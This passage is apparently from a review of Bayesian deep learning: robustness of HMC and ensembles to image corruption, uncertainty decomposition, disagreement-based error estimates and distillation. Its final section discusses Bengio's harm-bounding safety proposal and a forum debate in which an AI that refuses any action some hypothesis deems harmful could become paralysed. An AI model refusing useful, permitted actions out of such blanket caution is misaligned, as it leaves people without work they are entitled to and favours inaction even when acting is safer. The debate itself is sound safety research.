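| One SGD network | 83.44% | 71.04 ± 1.80% | 12.4 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45% | 75.40 ± 0.34% | 11.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.49% | 76.99 ± 0.39% | 11.5 |
| SGLD | 89.32% | 78.80 ± 0.17% | 10.5 |

The HMC average had the highest accuracy on clean images but the lowest on corrupted ones. It and the single SGD network were about equally accurate overall, with a difference well within the variation between runs, but the SGD network was better at high corruption intensities. The SGD network was right on 69 percent of the most heavily pixelated images, compared with 44 percent for the HMC average.

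Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a more faithful approximation to the posterior may be less robust. The two samplers whose predicted class most often matched HMC's on the corrupted images were only 76.4 and 73.4 percent accurate, below SGLD. But the single SGD network matched HMC least often and was hardly more accurate than HMC, so closeness to HMC cannot fully explain the differences in robustness.

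The HMC chains also agreed less on the corrupted images. One chain's average gave the same top class as the other two on 86.0 percent of the corrupted images, compared with 94.0 percent of the clean images. Some of the loss may therefore come from chains that did not cover the posterior well.

HMC had clearly poor accuracy and log-likelihood across the corruptions, but its ECE was sometimes better and sometimes worse than that of the other methods. One likely reason is that the HMC average was underconfident by about six points on clean images. It could therefore lose about six points of accuracy before becoming overconfident overall, even if its confidence did not fall, whereas an already overconfident SGD network had no such margin.

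Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues repeated the comparison on a small convolutional network, using 90 HMC samples and a deep ensemble of ten networks. On average, HMC had better log-likelihood and ECE than a single trained network, but at high corruption intensities it was much worse than the deep ensemble on both measures. For impulse noise and pixelation at the highest intensity, it was worse than even the single network.

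### Noisy digits and temperature

To study the effect on a smaller problem, Izmailov and colleagues trained a fully connected network on clean MNIST digits and added normally distributed noise to the test images. On clean digits, SGD and HMC had nearly the same accuracy. When the noise had a standard deviation of 3, SGD classified nearly 60 percent of the images correctly, while a single HMC sample classified only about 20 percent correctly, compared with 10 percent for random guessing.

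Averaging did not close the gap with SGD, though it could have if the samples' errors had been spread evenly across the wrong digits. Suppose that on each image 20 percent of the samples choose the right digit and about 9 percent choose each of the nine wrong ones. An average over many such samples would rank the right digit first every time, although with a confidence of only about 0.2 if each sample is nearly certain of its choice. Since the actual average still did worse than SGD, many samples must have favoured the same wrong digits.

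HMC at a posterior temperature of 0.001 performed about as well as SGD. Izmailov and colleagues explain this by the training loss. Ordinary HMC samples fit the training data less well than SGD networks do, while cold samples fit it about as well. Averaging makes up for the poorer fit on clean images but not on noisy ones. Changing the prior's width at a temperature of 1 did not close the gap with SGD.

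Cooling was also expected to help on CIFAR-10-C, but later experiments confirmed this only for noise. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.01 improved accuracy on noisy images but gave only a marginal gain across all the CIFAR-10 corruptions. On MNIST, cooling made predictions worse for brightened images and for images with stripes.

### Weights that the training data leave free

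Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose a mechanism that explains why noise is so harmful to HMC samples. The simplest case is a pixel near the edge of the image that is black, with value 0, in every training digit:

1. The network multiplies this pixel's value by a weight for each unit in its first layer. The product is always 0 during training, so these weights do not affect the likelihood.
2. If the prior treats these weights as independent of the others, their posterior is the same as their prior. Writing $w_0$ for them and $w_r$ for the rest,

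$$p(w_0, w_r \mid D) \;\propto\; p(D \mid w_r)\,p(w_r)\,p(w_0)$$

3. Every posterior sample therefore contains random values of $w_0$ with the full spread of the prior. On clean test images they do no harm, because the pixel is still black.
4. Noise gives the pixel a value other than 0. The first layer multiplies that value by a random weight and passes the result on to the rest of the network.

Suppose an image has 100 such pixels, the noise has a standard deviation of 3 and the prior on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1. The pixels then add a random amount with a standard deviation of $0.1 \times 3 \times \sqrt{100} = 3$ to the input of each first-layer unit.

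An ordinary trained network avoids this problem. Weight decay penalises large weights, and training with it approximates the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, which is the set of weights with the highest posterior density. If a weight has no effect on the likelihood, its MAP value is the prior's peak, which is zero. The network therefore ignores the pixel whatever its value. A deep ensemble averages several such networks, so it avoids the problem too.

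The mechanism suggests another reason why cooling helps against noise. Cooling multiplies the variance of the free weights by $T$, so a temperature of 0.001 cuts their standard deviation to about 3 percent of its former value. In the example, this reduces the random input from 3 to about 0.09.

If some weighted sum of the pixels is constant over the training images, as when one pixel never varies, the training data leave one direction in weight space undetermined for every first-layer unit. Posterior samples keep the prior's spread in that direction, and any corruption that changes the sum makes this spread affect the unit's pre-activation. In a convolutional network, the same argument applies to the small image patches that each filter processes.

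Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested this by sorting directions in MNIST images by how much the training data vary along them. Along directions with almost no variation, the sampled weights followed the prior almost exactly, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Noise along the 50 directions with the least variation hurt the HMC average but not the MAP network. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation. By the same argument, shifting a digit sideways should be harmless to convolutional networks because it hardly changes the variation within small patches, and convolutional HMC networks performed well on shifted digits.

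Very small training sets should cause the same problem, because they leave more directions undetermined. With 50 training digits, HMC classified 53.4 percent of clean test images correctly, and the MAP network 66.4 percent. With 1,000, both classified about 90 percent correctly.

The free weights differ from sample to sample, so one might expect averaging to cancel their effects. It does so only in part. The table shows accuracy for averages of different sizes in a fully connected MNIST network:

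| Corruption | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 85.3% | 90.7% | 91.3% |
| Stripe | 28.2% | 34.8% | 38.0% |
| Brightness | 23.7% | 22.3% | 23.4% |

For impulse noise and stripes, some errors varied from sample to sample, and averaging more samples removed them. For brightened images, the average of 1,200 samples still favoured a wrong digit on three quarters of the test set.

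The average over a correct posterior is provably calibrated, even on shifted images, provided that the same true weights generate their labels. These failures are consistent with that proof because the prior is wrong. It treats corner pixels as no less relevant than those in the middle, although noise that brightens a corner does not change the digit. Training data can often correct a wrong prior, but here they carry no information about the weights on the corner pixels.

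### Changing the prior or the inputs

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose giving the free weights a narrow prior. Their EmpCov prior for the weights of a first-layer unit is

$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. In a direction in which the inputs have variance $\sigma^2$, the prior variance is $\alpha\sigma^2 + \epsilon$. Where the inputs do not vary at all, only $\epsilon$ remains and the weights stay close to zero. For convolutional networks, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the image patches.

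The HMC average did better with this prior on most corruptions, especially noise, and on images from other collections. On CIFAR-10-C it roughly matched the deep ensemble in log-likelihood and ECE, which no other Bayesian version in the comparison did consistently. Heavier-tailed priors, which allow occasional large weights, did not solve the problem.

With EmpCov, the HMC average still did worse than the MAP network on images with altered contrast. A convolutional network on MNIST improved little until a second prior also constrained the sum of each filter's weights. EmpCov also did not help against the ten misleading pixels. For the fully connected network, log loss rose from 0.598 to 1.146. Those pixels vary a lot in the training data, so the prior allows them large weights.

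Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, correct the inputs to each layer instead, which allowed them to reuse the published HMC samples. Their method, ShiftMatch, takes a batch of corrupted test images and transforms the signals in every layer so that their means and spatial covariances match those of the training images:

$$\tilde H_{\text{test}}\, C_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}\, C_{\text{train}}^{1/2} + M_{\text{train}}$$

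Here $\tilde H_{\text{test}}$ holds the test signals minus their mean, $C_{\text{test}}$ and $C_{\text{train}}$ are the test and training covariance matrices, and $M_{\text{train}}$ is the training mean. The formula changes nothing for the training images, so the likelihood and the posterior stay the same.

At the highest corruption level, ShiftMatch improved HMC's performance by 24.6 percent and a deep ensemble's by 12.4 percent. HMC with ShiftMatch also outperformed a plain deep ensemble, but this comparison favours HMC because the plain ensemble had no access to a batch of corrupted images. The larger gain for HMC supports the proposed mechanism. The sampled weights are unchanged but work much better once the signals vary in the same directions as in training.

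*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) handles undetermined weights differently, using a prior that depends on the test inputs and makes predictions less certain far from the training data. The paper notes that an input that barely varies in training is almost indistinguishable from a constant, so its coefficient could be high or low. It reports better accuracy and calibration than existing methods under shift. EmpCov makes the network nearly ignore the new variation, which is right if that variation is noise, but greater uncertainty is more appropriate if the variation might carry information about the class.

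### Coverage of prediction sets

A classifier can also express uncertainty by giving a set of classes instead of one. To build a 95 percent set, a user adds classes from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds 0.95. If the average gives "cat" 0.60, "dog" 0.30 and "frog" 0.07, the set contains all three. Coverage is the share of images whose true class is in the set.

*On the Out-of-Distribution Coverage of Combining Split Conformal Prediction* (Scemama and Kapusta, 2023) compares such sets with those from conformal prediction, which uses held-out labelled images to choose a cutoff that gives the desired coverage. This coverage is guaranteed for new images only if they come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. The table shows results for 95 percent sets on clean CIFAR-10 images, using a network based on AlexNet.

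| Predictor | Coverage of plain sets | Classes per plain set | Classes per conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SGD network | 88% | 1.38 | 2.12 |
| Deep ensemble | 95% | 1.76 | 1.72 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 99% | 2.97 | 1.85 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 99% | 2.82 | 1.80 |
| Laplace approximation | 99% | 4.96 | 2.06 |

On corrupted images, variational inference and stochastic-gradient HMC had the lowest accuracy, but their plain sets covered the true class more often than those of SGD or the deep ensemble. Both methods were underconfident on clean images, and this improved their coverage under shift. Larger sets cover more, but these were still far smaller than a set of all ten classes, which would be useless.

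Conformal prediction made the sets from stochastic-gradient HMC less conservative, shortening them by about one class and lowering coverage on shifted images by about 20 percentage points. For the overconfident SGD network, it lengthened the sets and raised coverage. Scemama and Kapusta found the same pattern on medical scans showing organs from a different angle, where conformal prediction lowered coverage by about 21 points for stochastic-gradient HMC and raised it by about 10 for the SGD network.

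Full HMC was not in this comparison. Its average is also underconfident on clean images, so conformal prediction would probably shorten its sets too.

### Shifts outside the laboratory

Artificial corruptions may not represent the shifts that occur when classifiers are used in practice. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, tested approximate Bayesian methods on six tasks from WILDS, a collection of datasets with real shifts. The tasks include recognising animals at new camera locations, classifying land use in satellite images from later years, and rating reviews by new authors. They also averaged over several separately trained versions of each method that approximates one region of the posterior.

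On the image classification tasks, these ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than the single-region methods. They were nearly always less overconfident across all the tasks. But where the single-region methods were already fairly well calibrated, averaging tended to make the predictions underconfident. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that averaging reliably lowers confidence but does not automatically improve calibration.

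Averaging barely helped on the two text tasks. All members started from the same pretrained language model, and Seligmann and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning (further training on the task) left them in the same region of the posterior. If so, they would make mostly the same errors. Sharing a starting point can't be the only cause, because the image classifiers also started from shared pretrained weights and still benefited from averaging. Both text tasks used the same architecture, so the failure may be specific to it.

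More recent tests mostly confirm that ensembles help under shift. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks on eight tasks, including classifying mammograms from different scanners and photographs from new places. Ensembles of three were better calibrated on shifted images than their members, regardless of calibration method. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models (large pretrained networks) did best.

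They also found that temperature scaling each member before averaging worked better on shifted images, while scaling after averaging was often better on unshifted ones. This fits Rahaman and Thiery's earlier finding that an average of individually calibrated members is underconfident. That underconfidence hurts calibration on unshifted images, but on shifted images it partly offsets the drop in accuracy.

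Ensembles still make large errors on heavily corrupted images. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, a deep ensemble was the best of the four methods at the highest corruption intensity in CIFAR-10-C, but its accuracy was only 57.5 percent and its ECE was 0.206. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* found that the advantage of deep ensembles over approximations of a single region grew at the highest corruption intensity in CIFAR-100-C.

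Newer samplers can also be robust. *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) reports that its sampler outperformed the baseline methods on CIFAR-10-C and on newly collected photographs of the same classes. This is compatible with the 2021 result for full HMC, since SGLD and other small-batch samplers were already more robust than HMC in that experiment.

Recalibrating on clean data helps little under shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite-image foundation models on images with added cloud. For one model under heavy cloud, temperature scaling fitted on clear images left the ECE almost unchanged (0.400 before, 0.403 after). Deep ensembles only partly reduced the calibration error. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, which models a distribution over functions, roughly halved the model's overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy.

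## Which uncertainty estimates to trust

A user with several posterior samples can judge how uncertain a prediction is from one network's confidence, the average's confidence, or the disagreement between the samples. These measures often conflict. In the earlier example, seven samples give the true class of an image a probability of 0.99 and three give it 0.01. Each network has a confidence of 0.99, the average has a confidence of 0.696, and the samples disagree strongly. If all ten samples had given 0.696, the average would be the same but the samples would not disagree.

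### Confidence and the cost of errors

Suppose a company uses a classifier to label images. A wrong label costs $10, and paying a person to check an image costs $1, so a check is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 10 percent. One network's confidence of 0.99 implies an expected cost of $0.10 without a check, so the company would skip the check. The model average's confidence of 0.696 implies an expected cost of $3.04, so the company would pay for the check. If the average is calibrated, unchecked images with that confidence will cost $3.04 each on average in the long run, whether the samples disagree or all give 0.696.

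*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) generalises this reasoning. It measures uncertainty by the loss a user should expect from the best available action. For a prediction of a single number, scored by squared error, that loss is the variance. For a list of probabilities, scored by log loss, it is the entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$. By the same rule, if the user must pick one class and all errors are equally bad, the measure is 1 minus the confidence.

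A calibrated model average is enough for a single decision. Disagreement among the posterior samples matters when the user can collect more labels or has reason to doubt that the average is calibrated.

### Splitting the average's entropy

The average's entropy is the sum of the samples' mean entropy and a term that measures their disagreement. To derive this, start from the Kullback–Leibler divergence of sample $s$ from the average, $\sum_k p_{sk}\ln(p_{sk}/\bar p_k)$, and take its mean over the $S$ samples:

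$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_s\sum_k p_{sk}\ln\frac{p_{sk}}{\bar p_k} \;=\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_s\sum_k p_{sk}\ln p_{sk} \;-\; \sum_k \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k$$

The first term on the right is minus the mean entropy of the samples, and the second, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the average. Rearranging gives

$$H(\bar p) \;=\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_s H(p_s) \;+\; I$$

where $I$ is the mean divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all samples make the same prediction. $I$ is also the mutual information between the label and the choice of sample, which is the amount that seeing the label would be expected to reveal about which samples are right. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the highest possible entropy for two classes is 0.693.

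| | Seven samples at 0.99, three at 0.01 | Ten samples at 0.696 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average | 0.614 | 0.614 |
| Mean entropy of the samples | 0.056 | 0.614 |
| Mutual information | 0.558 | 0 |

If a person gives the image in the middle column the majority's class as its label, Bayes' rule raises the majority's share of the posterior from 70 to 99.6 percent. If the label is the other class, the minority's share rises from 30 to 97.7 percent. In the right-hand column, by contrast, no label can change the samples' relative probabilities.

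This is why mutual information is popular in active learning, where a developer chooses which examples to pay people to label. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), the split is also standard for detecting unfamiliar inputs and for deciding when a classifier should make no prediction.

Variance splits in a similar way. The variance of a class label, $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, equals the mean of $p_s(1-p_s)$ plus the variance of the $p_s$. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) prefers this version. For the divided samples, 0.212 = 0.010 + 0.202, and averaging lowers the Brier loss for that class by the last term, 0.202.

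### Data noise and ignorance

Two common readings of uncertainty estimates have problems. Researchers often take the mean entropy of the samples as "aleatoric" uncertainty, which is noise in the data that no amount of knowledge would remove, and the mutual information as "epistemic" uncertainty, which is ignorance that more data would remove.

The mean entropy measures noise in the data only if the samples estimate that noise correctly. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that it can be higher or lower than the true noise. In the earlier example, the networks have a confidence of 0.99 but one label in ten is wrong. With two classes, their mean entropy is 0.056, while the entropy of the actual labels is 0.325. The mutual information is zero, so neither term would reveal the overconfidence.

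Wimmer and colleagues also object that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. It is only 0.193 if the posterior spreads the probability of class 1 evenly between 0 and 1, but 0.693 if half the posterior puts that probability at 0 and the other half puts it at 1. Yet the second posterior arguably reflects more knowledge, because it rules out everything in between. This is a good reason not to call mutual information "ignorance", but it does not count against using it to choose which inputs to label. One label would show which half of the second posterior is right, but would reveal little about the probability under the first.

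Mutual information is also only an estimate of how far the entropy will fall with more data. In the evenly spread case, if the true probability of class 1 is 0.5, the entropy would stay at 0.693 even with unlimited labels for that input. If the true probability is 1, those labels would reduce the entropy to zero. The mutual information is 0.193 in both cases. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* warns that such estimates can be highly inaccurate, and suggests treating mutual information as a measure of how much the next label would reveal about the model's parameters.

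More data may not reduce the mutual information. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two kinds of input, A and B. A single hidden coin toss fixes the label of every B input, while each A input's label comes from its own separate coin toss. If the training data contain only A inputs, the mutual information for a B input stays at 0.693 however many more A inputs the developer adds. One labelled B input would reduce it to zero. Similarly, if a pixel is black in every training image, adding more such images doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the weights on that pixel.

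Young also proves that the disagreement in an ensemble of separately trained networks can reflect the training procedure instead of the mutual information. In one case, training leads every network to the same predictor, so disagreement vanishes even if the true mutual information is large. In Young's experiments it fell by three orders of magnitude while the true value stayed constant. In the other case, networks fit a fixed training set exactly, and the variance of their predictions at a new input $x_\star$ is

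$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x_\star\rVert^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the scale of the random starting weights and $P_N x_\star$ is the part of the input along directions that the training data leave free. Doubling the starting weights would therefore quadruple the disagreement, with no change in the data. Exact posterior samples don't depend on starting weights, but in those free directions they depend on the width of the prior in much the same way.

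Despite these problems, disagreement has been useful in practice. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) cites successes in active learning and in detecting misclassified or unfamiliar inputs. But *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* cites a 2025 finding that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty become nearly random when the data are ambiguous. These results may be compatible, because when nearly all labels are clear, as on CIFAR-10, there is little data noise that could be mistaken for epistemic uncertainty.

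### Disagreement and test error

Disagreement between networks can also give an estimate of their error rate without labels. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks and found that the share of test images on which the two predicted different classes was close to each network's error rate $\epsilon$. This share could have been anywhere from 0, if the networks made the same errors, to $2\epsilon$, if they never erred on the same image.

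They proved that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble's votes are calibrated. For two classes, take all the images on which a share $q$ of the networks votes for class 0:

1. Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such an image with probability $2q(1-q)$.
2. Calibration means that a share $q$ of these images belong to class 0. On those, a random network errs with probability $1-q$.
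3. The remaining share, $1-q$, belong to class 1. On those, a random network errs with probability $q$.
4. The error rate is therefore $q(1-q) + (1-q)q$, which is also $2q(1-q)$.

In the threshold example, where the share $m$ of votes for label 1 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across images, two samples disagree on $\int_0^1 2m(1-m)\,dm = 1/3$ of the images. A single sample's error rate is also 1/3, while the average's is 1/4.

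The equality fails if the average is not calibrated. If the true threshold always lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two samples disagree on a third of the images, but each misclassifies only 25 percent. If the threshold always lies within 0.1 of either end of its range, each misclassifies 45 percent. The HMC average on CIFAR-10 was underconfident, as in the first case, so two HMC samples probably disagree on more images than either gets wrong.

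Jiang and colleagues measured both rates for 18-layer ResNets trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 100 networks in each row:

| What differs between the networks | Test error | Disagreement | Calibration error of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 0.044 |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% | 0.049 |
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.098 |
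| Order of the training images | 33.5% | 30.2% | 0.101 |

The calibration error here sums errors over all ten classes, so it can't be compared with an ordinary ECE. As the proof suggests, the gap between test error and disagreement is larger where the votes are less well calibrated. The two lower rows are closer to posterior samples, which share their training data. In those rows, disagreement understated the test error by about three percentage points.

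A single pair of networks usually gave a good estimate, although an ensemble of two is badly calibrated. The proof concerns the expectation over many pairs, so it does not explain why a single pair works well. Jiang and colleagues also tested networks on pictures in a different style from the training images, such as sketches instead of photographs. With pretrained networks, the equality held approximately for all but three combinations of styles.

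Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. To estimate the error on new images without labels, a user first has to know that the ensemble is calibrated on those images, and checking this requires labels. With the labels, the user could count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think calibration is a reasonable assumption for images like the training data.

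Kirsch and Gal trained 25 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 to test whether calibration can be taken for granted. They evaluated the networks on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Calibration worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The assumption of calibration is therefore least reliable on the images where a user most needs the uncertainty estimate. Even so, test error rose almost linearly with disagreement, which the calibration theory does not explain.

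Their other criticism is that the disagreement rate measures total uncertainty. If each network draws its answer from its predicted probabilities, two answers differ with probability $1 - \sum_k \bar p_k^2$, which depends only on the average prediction $\bar p$. With two classes, this probability is 0.423 both when 70 percent of posterior samples give one class 0.99 and the rest give it 0.01, and when every sample gives it 0.696. Jiang and colleagues compared only the top classes, which gives a disagreement rate of 0.42 in the first case and zero in the second. But if 0.696 is calibrated, the networks in the second case are wrong on about 30 percent of such images even though they all agree, so a low disagreement rate does not guarantee a low error rate.

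*Bound to Disagree* (2026) avoids the calibration assumption by comparing a network with a second model whose error rate has a proven upper limit. The network can be wrong only where the second model is wrong or where the two disagree. If the second model errs on at most 12 percent of inputs and the two disagree on 3 percent, the network errs on at most 15 percent, plus a margin for sampling error. This limits the overall error rate but does not identify which inputs the network gets wrong.

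### Deploying one network

Running hundreds of networks for each prediction often takes too much compute, so a developer may deploy only one. The calibration error of the Bayesian model average does not apply to that network. On CIFAR-10, the HMC average was underconfident while its samples were overconfident, so a correction fitted to the average would make a single sample more overconfident.

Temperature scaling fitted to the single network can correct its overall confidence. Take the earlier hypothetical test set on which ten samples, all with a confidence of 0.99, agree on 2,000 images and split seven to three on 1,000. A single sample is right on 99 percent of the first group and 58 percent of the second. A temperature of 2.6 lowers a sample's confidence to 0.853 on every image, which matches its overall accuracy:

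| Predictor | Confidence where samples agree | Confidence where they split | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| One sample, temperature-scaled | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.42 |
| Average of ten | 0.99 | 0.696 | 0.24 |

The scaled sample has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is too low on two thirds of the images and far too high on the rest. No temperature can fix this, because the single network gives the same confidence to both groups. Real networks vary their confidence from image to image, so they lose less information than this one.

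In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020) measured how much of the benefit of Bayesian methods remains after temperature scaling. Scaling greatly reduced the differences in log loss between ordinary networks and several approximate Bayesian methods. In most cases, ordinary networks then matched variational inference, dropout and a Laplace approximation. Much of the apparent advantage of those methods could therefore be obtained by adjusting a single constant. They also found that averaging dozens of samples from most methods was only as good as averaging a few separately trained networks.

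Another recommended option that needs only one stored network is to average its predictions over several altered copies of the input, such as shifted or mirrored images. This was a surprisingly strong baseline, but it requires running the network several times for each prediction. It also measures how sensitive the network is to the alterations, not how much of the posterior disagrees with the network's predictions.

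Distillation tries to keep the information from the average. A developer trains one "student" network to reproduce the average's probabilities $\bar p_k$ by minimising

$$-\sum_k \bar p_k(x) \ln q_k(x)$$

where $q_k(x)$ are the student's probabilities. For each input, the loss is lowest when $q = \bar p$, so a perfect student would give 0.696 on the split images and 0.99 on the others. It still could not tell a user whether 0.696 came from disagreement or from ten samples that all gave 0.696. Preserving that distinction would require a second output, such as the mutual information.

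*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) shows that distillation does not necessarily transfer a large network's calibration to a small one. It offers two alternatives. The first uses held-out data to build a set of probability distributions around the small network's prediction that contains the large network's prediction with high probability. The second runs the small network first and passes the input to the large one unless their decisions are likely to match. Both methods guarantee closeness to the large network, so their value depends on how well calibrated the large network is.

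According to Sommer and Rügamer, the two main unsolved problems in sampling-based Bayesian deep learning are exploring the posterior sufficiently and distilling its samples faithfully. Until there is a reliable distillation method, a developer should measure the student network's calibration directly, as for any other network.

### Thompson sampling

Some algorithms deliberately act on a single posterior sample. Thompson sampling, a method for making repeated choices while learning from the results, draws one sample from the posterior in each round, takes the action that is best according to that sample, and updates the posterior with the result. It therefore chooses each action with the posterior probability that the action is best.

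Suppose a website can show one of two advertisements. Years of data show that 60 percent of visitors respond to A. B is new, and its response rate is 30 percent in 70 percent of posterior samples and 90 percent in the rest, for an average of 48 percent. If the website always picks the advertisement with the higher average, it shows A forever and collects no data on B. Thompson sampling shows B to about 30 percent of the first visitors. Their responses soon reveal whether B's rate is 30 or 90 percent, and the algorithm settles on the better advertisement.

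This exploration lowers the expected response rate for the first visitor to $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.48 = 0.564$, compared with 0.6 for A alone. The loss is acceptable because the website may gain 30 percentage points on every later visitor. The sampled response rate is a poor estimate of B's true rate, but the samples only have to vary enough for the algorithm to try each plausible option.

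The argument depends on there being feedback and on mistakes being tolerable. If a classifier labels a medical scan once and receives no feedback, acting on a random draw has no benefit, and the model average gives the lower expected loss.

### Fine-tuned language models

Direct evidence on language models is still limited. In the 2025 experiment with Llama 3 that Sommer and Rügamer cite, researchers drew posterior samples with stochastic-gradient HMC. On one task, detecting text unlike the fine-tuning data, the samples had an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for one network trained by SGD. AUROC here is the probability that a method ranks a random unfamiliar input as more uncertain than a random familiar one, so chance is 0.5.

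This is a large improvement, but AUROC depends only on how a method ranks inputs. Halving every uncertainty score would leave AUROC unchanged, so the result does not show that the averaged probabilities were calibrated. The comparison also lacks a deep ensemble, which might have achieved much of the same gain.

The evidence for ensembles is more directly about probabilities. In 2026, Heiss and colleagues achieved gains by adjusting the disagreement between fine-tuned language models, which suggests that the unadjusted disagreement was often too large or too small. Seligmann and colleagues found on text tasks that averaging such models does not always help.

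### Bounding the probability of harm

Thompson sampling uses disagreement between hypotheses to explore, but Yoshua Bengio has proposed using it for caution. He writes in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that a very capable AI must not make confidently wrong predictions about the harm an action could cause. In his proposal, an AI keeps a posterior over hypotheses about the world and rejects an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts major harm. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones and predicts major harm, the AI will not take the action.

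The paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* derives limits on the probability of harm under the true but unknown hypothesis. A simple version shows why the average alone is not enough. If the true hypothesis has a share $w$ of the posterior, the average probability of harm is at least $w$ times the true one, so

$$p_{\text{true}}(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \frac{\bar p(\text{harm})}{w}$$

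With an average of 0.001 and $w = 0.01$, the true probability of harm could be as high as 0.1. A calibrated average would still match the frequency of harm over many such cases, but it guarantees nothing about this one. The forum post *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which introduces the paper, describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" and not a formal proof of safety.

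In the forum thread *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, a sceptic argues that an ordinary ensemble would do about as well. On this view, training a network from a random start is roughly the same as drawing a posterior sample, so $N$ networks can estimate the average probability of harm. The sceptic cites Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the mean of $N$ independent draws is likely to be from the true mean, but concedes that an ensemble cannot rule out probabilities below about $1/N$.

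Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that, with 95 percent confidence, the posterior average probability of harm exceeds the ensemble's mean by at most $\sqrt{\ln 20/(2N)}$, which shrinks slowly, as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The bound is tighter if all $N$ samples give harm a probability of zero. If a share $u$ of the posterior gave it a higher probability, all $N$ draws would miss that share with probability $(1-u)^N$, which equals 0.05 when $u$ is about $3/N$. The average probability of harm can't exceed $u$, so with 95 percent confidence it is at most about $3/N$.

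| Independent samples | Limit from Hoeffding's inequality | Limit if every sample gives zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.030 |
| 720 | 0.046 | 0.0042 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | 0.000003 |

Ten networks can therefore all predict safety even when the posterior average probability of harm is 26 percent. Even the upper limit from 720 samples would be far too high for a catastrophic action. Defenders of Bengio's proposal in the thread argue that access to the whole posterior would let a user choose how small a probability to act on, depending on the stakes.

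The sceptic replies that very small probabilities would not be useful anyway, because some hypothesis will always predict harm. For example, one hypothesis might predict harm whenever humans would not understand what is happening. An AI that avoided every action that any hypothesis predicted to be harmful would never act. A defender in the comments on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, answers that hypotheses can differ in detail and still agree on what matters. Any particular floor plan for a random building may have a probability below one in a million, but nearly all plausible plans include a door. This answer works for actions that almost every hypothesis predicts to be safe, but not for new kinds of action, on which the hypotheses may disagree.

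Another participant considers some paralysis acceptable. An AI too cautious to take over a burning aeroplane could still do useful research. The danger is that its developers would keep lowering its caution until it did something. Inaction can also cause harm, so a rule that only examines the harm from acting favours inaction even when acting is safer.

The two sides disagree most about unfamiliar inputs. The defender points out that neural networks often learn only one of several patterns that fit the training data, like a network that was meant to distinguish types of tank but learned to tell day from night. A posterior over all the patterns might reveal the ambiguity. The sceptic answers that with the usual prior for neural networks, many posterior samples will rely on the same misleading pattern, much as an ensemble's members would. The sceptic adds that if a different prior would help,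 developers could train ordinary networks to match it. The defender concedes that a Bayesian method and an ensemble should behave similarly if the ensemble is very large, but thinks the Bayesian method might achieve this with less computation or allow stronger proofs.

The CIFAR-10 experiments favour the sceptic on this point, since the HMC average was less accurate than a deep ensemble on corrupted images. However, they tested only one kind of prior, so they do not rule out better ones. The sceptic also has anecdotal support from a commenter, who recalls that a 2021 attempt at DeepMind to add a Bayesian final layer to a large language model did no better than ensembling.

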